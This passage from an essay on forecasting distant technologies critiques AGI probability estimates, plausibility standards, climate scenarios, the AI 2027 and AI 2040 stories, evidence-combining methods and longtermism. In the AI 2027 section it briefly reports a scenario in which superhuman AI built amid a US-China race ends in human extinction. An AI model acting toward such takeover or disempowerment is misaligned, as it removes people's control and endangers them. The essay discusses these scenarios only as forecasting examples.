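| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **11%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the main criticisms. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", but deny that they overlooked other routes, since their steps don't assume any particular algorithm. They also say that their estimates are properly conditional. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does, but they also expect it to have a higher risk of war, because countries that are falling behind might lash out. This answers the simplest version of the multiple-stage objection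 well, since that version assumes that earlier successes always make later ones easier.

The weakest step is the 16% estimate for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect hardware to improve at most a hundredfold, so on their estimates AGI would have to need much less computing than the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain. If he is right, most of the gap disappears. The same uncertainty affects chip supply, because AGI that needs less computing is cheaper to run and also needs fewer chips.

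The optimistic reader raises most of the estimates only moderately but gets a total 28 times as high. Because small disagreements about each step compound, the 0.4% is much less certain than it looks. Leaving out robots raises the total only to 0.7%, so they are not the main reason it is low. The estimate should also allow for a mistake in the framework itself. If there is a 10% chance that the list of steps is badly wrong, and the true chance would then be 20%, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%.

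The essay is still useful because it shows how much has to happen before AI can do most human work cheaply, including physical work. But much of its argument depends on the 2043 deadline. A war over Taiwan in 2035 could prevent transformative AGI by 2043 but still leave time to develop it by 2070. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves think the chances of transformative AGI are much higher after 2043.

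### Attempts to make plausibility a standard

Writers who reject probabilities need some other way to exclude bad scenarios, and most choose plausibility. *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) distinguishes two uses of this disputed idea. People can use plausibility to exclude scenarios, or to imagine futures they would otherwise have missed. These uses can conflict, because a strict filter removes the strangest ideas first.

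In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) propose that a scenario is plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable". They list indications to look for and tried them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Such evidence could be that something has happened before, already happens in another city, or has worked in a trial.

Judging plausibility by precedent works better for water policy or public transport, where most proposals have been tried somewhere, than for transformative technology. In 1935 nobody had built a nuclear reactor or knowingly split a uranium nucleus, so a scenario with nuclear power stations in the 1950s would have failed most tests that depend on precedent. Fusion power would do better today because laboratories have produced the reaction, but such tests could not distinguish a 5% chance of fusion power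 by 2070 from a 50% chance.

*From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* defines plausibility psychologically, as the degree to which people can picture a future, tell it as a story and accept it as a basis for action. This definition may explain why some warnings lead to action and others don't. But it also makes a familiar future more plausible than an unprecedented one even if both are equally likely, and it means a good writer can raise a scenario's plausibility without new evidence.

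Nordmann, the philosopher who objected to treating possible technologies as established, places plausibility in a series of narrowing categories. *(Im)Plausibility2* starts with what is logically possible, then narrows this to what is physically possible, technically possible, feasible, plausible and finally probable. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is physically possible, but nobody could make one. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once used them, but not a plausible form of public transport today. The series ends with what actually happens, which Nordmann admits includes much that once seemed implausible.

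His main worry is what he calls "plausibility squared". One example is the claim that in a world with mind-reading machines, the police would arrest people before they committed crimes. The arrests may be plausible within a world that is itself implausible. Many scenarios for distant technology have this structure. A story about how governments would regulate emulated people can be carefully reasoned and still depend on a technology that is never developed.

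A forecaster using probabilities would multiply the chance that the machines will exist by the chance of early arrests if they do. Nordmann notes that plausibility has no index for combining the two judgements. He therefore proposes that people restate a claim about a future world before trying to settle a dispute over it. They can turn it into a question about an imaginary world, which they can judge as desirable or undesirable, or into a claim about trends in the present world.

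Nordmann's proposal would expose many hidden assumptions, but forecasters shouldn't adopt it as a general rule. Tsiolkovsky's argument for reaching orbit relied on physics, not on extending any trend of 1903. Nordmann's choice between imaginary worlds and present trends leaves little room for such arguments. He also points out that people in a changed future will have different values, so we can't judge what they will find acceptable by asking what we would accept. That is a good reason to widen the range of forecasts about how people will use a technology, even when the engineering is well understood.

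### How people read "plausible"

The case for plausibility assumes that the word "plausible" makes people consider more extreme futures than "probable" does. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this on 264 people with university degrees, recruited online. The participants studied diagrams of what drives Covid deaths and house prices in Britain. They also saw a starting figure, such as the median house price of £264,244 in August 2021, and gave a high and a low value for a date up to a year later. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and the third for "surprising" values.

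The average gap between the high and low house prices was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For monthly Covid deaths in England, the gaps were about 5,000, 7,000 and 25,000. People's ranges were therefore only slightly wider for "plausible" than for "probable", but much wider for "surprising". In a questionnaire afterwards, participants clearly distinguished surprise from the other two, but distinguished plausible from probable less consistently.

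The paper's abstract reports no significant difference between "probable" and "plausible". That is accurate for Covid deaths, but one test on house prices found that "plausible" ranges were wider (p = 0.039). The test was one-sided, and a two-sided version would have missed the usual significance threshold, so this is weak evidence of a small difference. The large Covid result for "surprising" is also less reliable than it looks, because a few enormous guesses strongly affected the average.

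The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise can take a group several days. The questions also concerned events no more than a year ahead. Nobody scored the ranges against what happened, so the experiment shows that the word "surprising" widens ranges but not whether it improves them. Still, writers should expect many readers to take "plausible" to mean close to "likely". Planners who want extreme scenarios should ask for surprising ones and then estimate separately how likely those are.

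### Climate scenarios to 2100

Climate scientists have long disputed whether scenarios should be published without probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios for the 21st century, grouped under four storylines, and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. Its 2001 assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year that policymakers needed to know how likely the dangerous end of the range was. He argued that if the experts didn't estimate it, everyone else would make their own guess. The guesses can differ a lot. Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives a 30% chance of more than 4.5°C, while assuming that the middle is most likely and that the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end gives 17%.

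Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that natural scientists' methods for estimating probabilities don't suit social developments. Emissions depend on population, technology and political choices that influence one another, and nobody can repeat the century to see how often each outcome occurs. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities would give a false impression of knowledge.

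The scenario writers were right that there is no frequency to measure, but a probability can also express a degree of belief, as it does in any forecast of a single event. Schneider's prediction came true within months, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Because the scenario writers had refused to assign probabilities, people who had not built the scenarios did so instead.

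The next dispute was about RCP8.5, the highest of the four scenarios in the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Its designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. That percentile depends on which scenarios researchers decided to write, so it is not a probability. But many studies of climate damage used RCP8.5 as "business as usual", and readers took it as a forecast.

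In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because RCP8.5 required about five times as much coal use by 2100 when cheaper energy was already displacing coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched the scenario to within 1%, and that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. This match is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios hardly differ in their first fifteen years. A better defence is that thawing soils or dying forests could release extra carbon, so warming might be as severe as in RCP8.5 even if people burned less coal than it assumes.

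Experts also disagreed about how likely very high emissions were. In 2018 Peter Christensen and colleagues combined a survey of growth forecasts with an economic model and found more than a 35% chance that emissions would exceed those in RCP8.5. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but gave no number.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of scenarios for the next round of climate models. They left out emissions as high as those in the old top scenario because they judge that falling renewable costs, climate policy and recent emissions have made that scenario implausible. The new high scenario has lower emissions but still assumes that countries abandon some of their existing climate policies. The scenarios again have no probabilities attached.

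Over fifteen years, the label for RCP8.5 changed from "business as usual" to "implausible", although its narrative stayed the same. If its designers had given it a probability in 2011, they could have lowered it gradually as solar power became cheaper, and people planning sea walls could have adjusted their designs each time. Because the scenario had only these two labels, many people saw the change as a reversal.

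### AI 2027 and AI 2040

A story can be a forecast or a recommendation, and readers should judge the two differently. A forecast is good if it comes true, but a recommendation can be good even if it is unlikely to come true, since people often ignore good advice.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is mainly a forecast. It describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and then splits into two endings. In one, a race between the United States and China ends in human extinction. In the other, the leading American company slows down and people survive. The writers said the second ending was not a recommendation.

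The title caused confusion because 2027 was roughly the year the writers thought most likely, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest later. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives an 80% chance that it will arrive in some other year, and her median is 2029. By the time the story appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

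Critics also attacked the model behind the dates. One, who writes as titotal, pointed out that it gave a lot of weight to a curve on which AI's time horizon grows ever faster until it becomes infinite. On such a curve, large changes in today's horizon hardly affect the date. The growth curves that reach infinity in the 2040s have the same weakness. The writers later revised the model.

People can at least check the story, because its details are dated. In early 2026 the writers graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. But Kokotajlo says AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also admits that a story he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 overestimated how much people would use AI for persuasion. These assessments are the forecasters' own, and they cover only the early, easier part of the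 story. They can't show whether the later part, about superhuman AI, is right.

*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, is harder to classify. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Researchers gradually learn to make AI trustworthy, and in 2040 humanity hands it control of the world. A consultant whom the project paid to criticize the draft calls it an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a set of recommendations. Readers can't tell whether the writers want a handover in 2040 or would prefer a slower one but consider it politically impossible.

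The scenario has a serious flaw, which is that its defenders can switch between recommendation and forecast to avoid criticism. If someone says the treaty is unlikely, they can answer that it is a recommendation, and if someone says the handover is too fast, they can answer that it is realistic. The consultant advised removing every date after the treaty, since the pace after that would depend on how quickly research succeeds and what voters want. The title still includes 2040, and many people who see only the title will take it as a prediction or a target.

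The same critic argues that the story could make a race between the United States and China more likely, because safety researchers who write as though the two countries are bound to distrust each other may make cooperation seem naive. He also doubts that AI will become powerful as suddenly as the story assumes, because its effects on the world have so far been small compared with its test scores. Kokotajlo denies that the project accepted a sudden jump uncritically and replies that AI is already speeding up research inside AI companies, which may be its most important effect. The two sides are partly discussing different claims, since AI can speed up AI research for years before it changes the rest of the economy.

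### Connecting stories to evidence

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasting and scenario methods for AGI in April 2026. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, instead of arguing over exact probabilities and then planning for one date. They advise planners to choose plausible and consequential cases, especially those for which nobody has prepared, and to resist planning for comfortable futures. They argue that preparing for harder cases often produces tools that work in easier ones.

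That is probably true of flexible resources such as skilled staff, but less so of expensive, specialized ones. A government that creates emergency powers for the sudden arrival of AGI in 2029 may gain little from them if AGI arrives slowly over forty years.

Their most useful suggestion is to attach triggers to a scenario, meaning observable events that would make planners reconsider it. For example, planners who expect AGI to take decades should revise their assumptions if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. For a fusion scenario, the trigger could be a reactor that makes all its own tritium. Triggers allow evidence to count against a scenario long before 2070, though they don't give it a probability.

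Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether anything she does would change that chance. She would learn more from two estimates, such as a 30% chance of a commercial fusion plant by 2060 if her government doubles research spending and 20% if it doesn't. Forecasters could explain the difference with a story for each case, and specialists could then dispute particular steps in each.

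## Combining the evidence into a weight

A minister who asks about brain emulation in 2080 might receive a physical argument, a base rate, some trend lines, an expert survey and a story. She can't simply average them, because they bear on different parts of the claim.

### Seven steps

A forecaster can combine these kinds of evidence by working through seven steps:

1. Word the claim so that strangers could settle it. For brain emulation, the claim could be that before 2081, a computer model built from a scan of one person's brain will correctly answer most of a set of questions about private memories that appear in no record. A language model trained on the person's diary would fail this test.
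2. Separate possibility from timing, and give a probability for each.
3. Set a prior for the timing from past cases, and name the reference class.
4. Update on specific signs of progress, and choose them before the results come in.
5. List the earlier events that would change everything, such as the arrival of AGI, and estimate the claim's probability with and without them.
6. Allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.
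7. Report a range, along with the observations that would move it.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice in the fourth step. Suppose a forecaster gives emulation by 2080 an 8% chance and decides to watch for a team that can predict a living fish's brain activity from its wiring map alone. She thinks this is twice as likely to happen by 2035 if emulation is coming by 2080 as it is otherwise. If it happens, her odds double from 8:92 to 16:92, or a probability of 15%. If another laboratory then repeats the result with the same method, she should hardly change her estimate, because a repeat was likely once the first result was known to be right.

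Forecasts by other people can overlap in the same way. Sarma and colleagues rate signals about AGI by how consistent and independent they are, and put growth in computing power near the top and predictions of specific years near the bottom. They point out that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Ten forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s may deserve little more weight than two or three independent ones.

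Skipping the fifth step turns a forecast into a projection. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality will exist up to 2050. He uses two methods, one based on demand for AI companions and workers and the other on the supply of chips, and both give a range from millions to tens of billions. He says AGI could sharply change these trends but doesn't model that change, so his numbers hold only if it doesn't occur.

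His study also shows why the last step is to give a range. In the median case, most of the systems are companions and assistants for consumers, but the average across all cases depends mainly on unlikely futures with enormous numbers of simulated people and artificial office workers. A reader given only one figure would not know which of these futures it described.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

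A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a model gives a technology a 2% chance of arriving by 2070. A forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound, and without it she would have estimated 15%. Her estimate should be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 6%, three times the model's figure. If the model had given 90%, her estimate would be 67.5%. With the same trust and fallback, her estimate would stay between 4.5% and 74.5% whatever the model's figure.

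The correction matters most for extreme figures. Ord and colleagues consider a safety report that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. If the catastrophe happened, the report would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

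Mistakes are common enough to make this realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers scrutinized every journal as closely as they do the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out what one form of lithium would contribute. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected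 metric ones. If a forecaster gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model an 85% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 95% chance of being correct, she should put the chance that the argument is sound at 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 73%.

Long arguments deserve less trust because any step may be wrong. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, a flaw was found. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. In this case, correcting the flaw made the estimated risk even lower.

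*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts judging dangerous experiments. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A judge can't simply accept that figure, because the chance of a mistake somewhere is far greater.

A separate argument for the same conclusion helps if it could not fail for the same reason. Suppose two independent models both give 2%, each has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the estimate holds if either model is sound. The chance that both are flawed is 9%, so the corrected estimate falls from 6% to about 3%. Two forecasts of AGI that both extend METR's time horizons would not provide this benefit, because an error in METR's tasks would affect both.

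The fallback is the hardest number to justify. For the collider, Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what probability to assign if the safety argument fails. Technology forecasters are better off because they can use the base rate they took as their prior. The fallback has to be a figure they would hold without the model, because raising it after seeing the model's results would count those results twice.

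### Brain emulation by 2080

Here is the procedure applied to a human brain emulation by 2080. The inputs are illustrative, and a specialist could reasonably dispute all of them.

Suppose the forecaster gives emulation a 90% chance of being feasible, leaving 10% for the possibility that essential details of the brain are too fine to scan or simulate. She gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2050, about what the experts on the LEAP panel imply. If emulation is feasible and AGI arrives before 2050, she gives emulation a 50% chance by 2080. If it is feasible but AGI doesn't arrive by 2050, she gives it 8%. Her estimate is

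0.9 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.08) = 0.223

or about 22%. The futures with early AGI contribute 18 of those 22 percentage points.

Base rates give some support to the 8%. If she counts from the Oxford roadmap of 2008, 18 years have passed without success and 54 remain. Davidson's formula then gives 15% if the first-year probability is 1/300 and 5% if it is 1/1000. She chooses a figure towards the lower end because so few people work on emulation.

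The base rate already includes projects that failed because their goals were impossible, so multiplying by 90% counts that risk twice, though the effect is small. A more serious fault is that the calculation ignores the chance that AGI arrives in, say, 2055, which would still leave 25 years for emulation. To check how much this matters, she can split the later dates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2065, which would give emulation a 25% chance, and a 40% chance that it comes later or never, which would give emulation a 5% chance. The total becomes 24%, so the simpler version was close enough.

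Almost no evidence supports the 50%. Thirty years with AGI would be a long time for research, but someone would still have to pay to scan a human brain. AGI might also remove much of the commercial motive, since few employers would pay for an emulated worker if they already had cheaper artificial ones.

This table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone:

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
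|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation is feasible | 70% | 17% | 98% | 24% |
| AGI before 2050 | 20% | 15% | 70% | 34% |
| Emulation by 2080 with early AGI | 20% | 12% | 80% | 33% |
| Emulation by 2080 without it | 2% | 19% | 20% | 29% |

The date of AGI and its effect on brain research matter most. A one-point change in the figure for a future without early AGI would move the estimate more than a one-point change in any other input, because that future is likelier, but the figure's plausible range is narrower. Feasibility matters least, since even complete certainty that emulation is feasible would raise the estimate only to 25%. A forecaster who wants to improve the estimate should therefore study how much AI speeds up neuroscience before spending more time on the argument for physical feasibility.

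She should also allow for the chance that the framework is wrong, perhaps because AGI arrives so gradually that "before 2050" has no clear meaning. If she gives the framework a 70% chance of being right and would otherwise estimate 10%, her overall estimate drops to 19%.

Setting all four inputs to their low values gives 4%, and setting them all to their high values gives 61%. That range is too wide to be useful, since she would have to be wrong in the same direction on all four inputs to reach either end. She might instead report about 20% and add that a well-informed person could reasonably say 10% or 35%. She should also say what would change her mind. In the original calculation, the estimate would rise to 45% if AGI arrived before 2050 and fall to 7% if it did not. Because her 20% is an average over these two futures, she should not expect to still hold it in 2050.

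### Should she report a number at all?

Supporters of single probabilities argue that nobody can avoid acting on one. A government that makes no plans for emulation behaves as though the chance were too low to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument using the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if she had a probability for every outcome.

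A forecaster who reports only 19%, as this view recommends, omits how stable that number is. A 19% based on four rough inputs could easily become 45% or 7%, unlike one based on a thousand past launches, and this matters to anyone who can wait before deciding. Savage's theorem also requires only consistency, which people with very different probabilities can all achieve.

Supporters of imprecise probability would have her report the whole interval her evidence allows, such as 7% to 35%. Under a common rule, she would then prefer one action to another only if it does better at every probability in the interval. Reporting the interval shows how weak the evidence is, but the rule can leave a planner without an answer. For example, if a policy is worth adopting only when the chance of emulation exceeds 20%, the rule favours neither adopting nor rejecting it.

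A very wide interval may also never narrow. Someone who starts with every probability between 0 and 100% will still have the full range after any amount of inconclusive evidence, because some starting probabilities will always be extreme enough to outweigh it. The ends of an interval are also no easier to justify than a single number. An interval is most useful beside a central estimate, where it shows whether the disagreement affects the decision.

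The British economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to replace probability with a measure of surprise. Derbyshire explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shackle would have people ask how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, given how they see the world today. The scale runs from no surprise to complete astonishment. For each strategy, a planner identifies the gain and the loss that most attract her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. She then compares strategies by these two "focus outcomes".

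One of Shackle's two main objections to probability was that some decisions change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. Shell's decision to cut its refining capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s was one such decision. This is a good reason not to rely on frequencies, but it doesn't affect probabilities that express a degree of belief.

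Shackle also objected, as Shell's planners did, that probabilities have to add up to 100%, whereas degrees of surprise don't because any number of outcomes can be unsurprising. He rejected reserving some probability for unknown outcomes because a forecaster would still have to adjust her numbers later, and Derbyshire agrees. I think this overstates the difficulty, since if she reserved 30% and a new outcome deserves 10%, she can take it from the reserve and leave the rest alone. The main difficulty is knowing how large the reserve should be.

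Using Shackle's method, the forecaster would report that neither the arrival of brain emulation by 2080 nor its absence would surprise her much. A planner can't tell from this that one is four times as likely as the other. The scale also works badly for long scenarios, because under Shackle's rules a sequence is only as surprising as its most surprising step. Ten unsurprising steps would make an unsurprising scenario, even if the probability that all ten happen is small.

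The philosopher Gregor Betz, writing about climate science, proposed an even stricter limit. He argued that when scientists can't justify probabilities, they should report which outcomes they have shown to be possible, which they have ruled out, and which people have described without showing either. For fusion, laboratories have shown that a fuel pellet can release more energy than the lasers deliver to it. Human brain emulation would belong in the third group.

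This prevents a forecaster from presenting a guess as knowledge. But human brain emulation would be on the same list as thousands of ideas that nobody takes seriously, so a planner would have no reason to prepare for it first. A serious danger could also stay on that list until it was too late to act.

### Policies that work in many futures

Robust decision making starts from the policies instead of the forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in 2003 in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer to generate many possible futures and test each policy in all of them. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in almost all of them, find the futures in which it fails, revise it and test it again.

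One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Suppose a government is considering how to prepare for emulated people. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including the damage from being unprepared:

| Policy | No emulation by 2080 | Emulation with long warning | Emulation with little warning | Largest regret |
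|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Keep a small expert team | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Build a full regulator now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The small team is never more than $2 billion worse than the best choice, so it is the most robust policy. The government can reach this answer without agreeing on how likely emulation is.

But choosing which futures to include already involves judging how probable they are. If the chance of emulation were one in a million, waiting would be sensible, although nothing in the table would change. Analysts can make almost any precaution look robust by including a bad enough future. If the two emulation futures are equally likely, the team has a lower expected cost than waiting when the total chance of emulation is above 11%. The forecaster's estimate of about 20% is above that threshold, as is nearly all of her range. The government doesn't need to know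 whether the right number is 15% or 30%, because the team has the lower expected cost either way. The forecaster can use this method to find which differences in probability would change the decision and are therefore worth arguing about.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for AGI. They favour spending that will be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as funding for people who can evaluate AI systems, and want governments to say openly when a policy makes sense only for an early or a late date. They also discuss the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. This is often true, but they warn that it can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution, because people can easily picture the damage from a disaster but can't count the inventions that a bad regulation prevented.

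### Whether predictability fades faster than the stakes grow

Even a well-founded probability may not help people decide what to do. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mostly on effects in the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it declines.

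He gives several reasons for pessimism besides forecasters' poor record. In complex systems, tiny differences today can produce large ones later, and nobody can measure the present precisely enough to track them. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries ahead, although founders of family fortunes may be an exception.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research to prevent a catastrophe that would end civilization would have a 2 × 10^−14 chance of making a difference, by the estimate in the published version of his paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He assumes that all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years could change the chance of survival by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about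 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of that work.

Later events can also cancel the benefit; for example, another disaster could destroy the civilization that the research had saved. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper calls such events "exogenous nullifying events". Assuming humanity spreads through space, the research does more expected good than the health programmes only if the yearly chance of such an event is below about 0.0135%, or 1 in 7,400.

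A simplified version shows why the answer depends so heavily on that rate. Suppose the stakes grow with the cube of time, as they would if a civilization spread in every direction at a constant speed, and the chance that an effect lasts *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The expected stakes at time *t* are then proportional to

*t*³ × e^(−*rt*)

This rises until *t* = 3/*r* and then falls towards zero, so predictability eventually fades faster than the stakes grow. But at Tarsney's critical rate, the peak is about 22,000 years away. The total over all time is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so halving *r* makes the total 16 times larger. If humanity stays on Earth and the stakes are constant, the total is proportional to 1/*r*, so halving *r* only doubles it.

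Uncertainty about *r* favours the distant future. A 1% chance that *r* is ten times lower than the best guess adds 0.01 × 10⁴, or 100, times as much to the expected value as the best guess does. Tarsney therefore concludes that longtermism looks strong to someone willing to act on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends on those chances.

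Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that most actions have little predictable effect on the distant future. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population or poverty between the most and least damaged areas. Some effects may have lasted much longer, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa hit hardest by the slave trade, but these cases are rare and some are disputed.

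Where lasting effects do exist, good and bad possibilities may largely cancel. Thorstad models a forecast of an action's value as the truth plus random noise. If the forecaster begins with no idea whether the action will do good or harm, she should multiply the forecast by

*D* = 1/(1 + noise variance / variance of the true values)

She should halve the forecast if the noise is as large as the typical true value, and keep only a tenth of it if the noise is three times as large. Larger stakes increase the variance of the true values, so *D* falls with distance only if the noise grows faster than the stakes. Whether it does is Tarsney's question, which can't be settled from the formula alone.

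Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who defends longtermism, has pointed out that the possible good and bad effects of a choice don't always cancel out. A driver's choice of route might affect who is born a century from now, but the driver has no reason to expect good effects rather than bad ones, so can treat them as cancelling. Someone deciding whether to fund brain mapping has serious reasons on both sides, since it might lead to treatments for dementia or to emulated people whose owners mistreat them. The funder can't assume that these reasons balance, and may have no idea how to weigh them.

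Prediction also works well in some cases. Thorstad accepts that searching for dangerous asteroids may have been worthwhile mainly for its long-term effects. Astronomers have spent about $70 million mapping roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which strike about once in 600,000 years. Orbits follow well-tested physics, so astronomers can predict them decades ahead, and nobody doubts that avoiding an impact would be good.

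The argument matters less for 2080 than for the distant future that longtermists discuss, which for Tarsney begins a thousand years from now. Tetlock's forecasters still had some skill at 25 years, and people can care about their grandchildren's lives without accepting longtermism. But predicting an event is easier than predicting how an action will affect it. A forecaster can reasonably give emulation a 20% chance by 2080 and still not know whether a law passed in 2027 would make the outcome better or worse.

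### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves a thousand lives on average. If someone still refuses, the stranger can promise to save even more lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and it is a problem for any method that multiplies probabilities by stakes.

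One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. In an online discussion of longtermism, the philosopher Richard Chappell says he is inclined to treat astronomical stakes in such cases as a sign that the probability is proportionately negligible. If a promise a million times larger is also a million times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. Chappell finds large benefits from preventing human extinction much more credible. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on his judgement of each claim, and people who judge differently will discount different claims.

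The correction for faulty arguments raises tiny probabilities, but this need not make the problem worse. Even if our reasoning could always be wrong, that is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil in case it destroys the world. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. The fallback in their formula is the probability we would assign without the argument, which is also tiny for a claim that a stranger has just invented.

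*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the problem is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is correct for the forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where even the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. The argument does not apply to every scenario with enormous stakes.

People can estimate some tiny probabilities well. A lottery operator knows each ticket's chance of winning, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact by counting craters and asteroids. Without a frequency or a physical model, people can't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion by judgement alone, and their answers depend heavily on the format of the question. When a decision depends on such a number, a forecaster should say that she can't estimate a probability that small, and should not multiply a guess by a trillion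 lives.

### Standards for a distant scenario

A scenario more than thirty years ahead deserves weight in a decision if it meets these standards:

- It makes a claim that someone could grade, with a date. Otherwise no outcome could count against it. "AI will transform society" fails.
- It gives separate probabilities for whether the technology is possible and whether it will arrive in time, because different evidence bears on each. A design that breaks no physical law fails if its supporters go straight from there to a date.
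- It starts from a named reference class, so that readers can see how much work the later evidence has to do. A scenario fails if its only support is a few years of rapid progress.
- It gives estimates with and without the earlier events that matter most. An average can hide two opposite futures. A projection of brain research to 2080 fails if it assumes that people will do all the research.
- It includes the chance that its own argument is wrong, since that chance is often larger than the probability the argument produces. Scenarios that supporters call inevitable fail, and so do those that critics put at one in a billion after a long chain of guesses.
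- It comes with a range and with observations, some of them due within about ten years, that would move the estimate. People can then correct it before 2070. A story that fits whatever happens in the next two decades fails.
- Its importance doesn't depend on a probability too small for anyone to estimate, because the size of the imagined outcome would then settle every decision. A scenario fails if the only reason to act on it is a one-in-a-trillion chance of an astronomical benefit.
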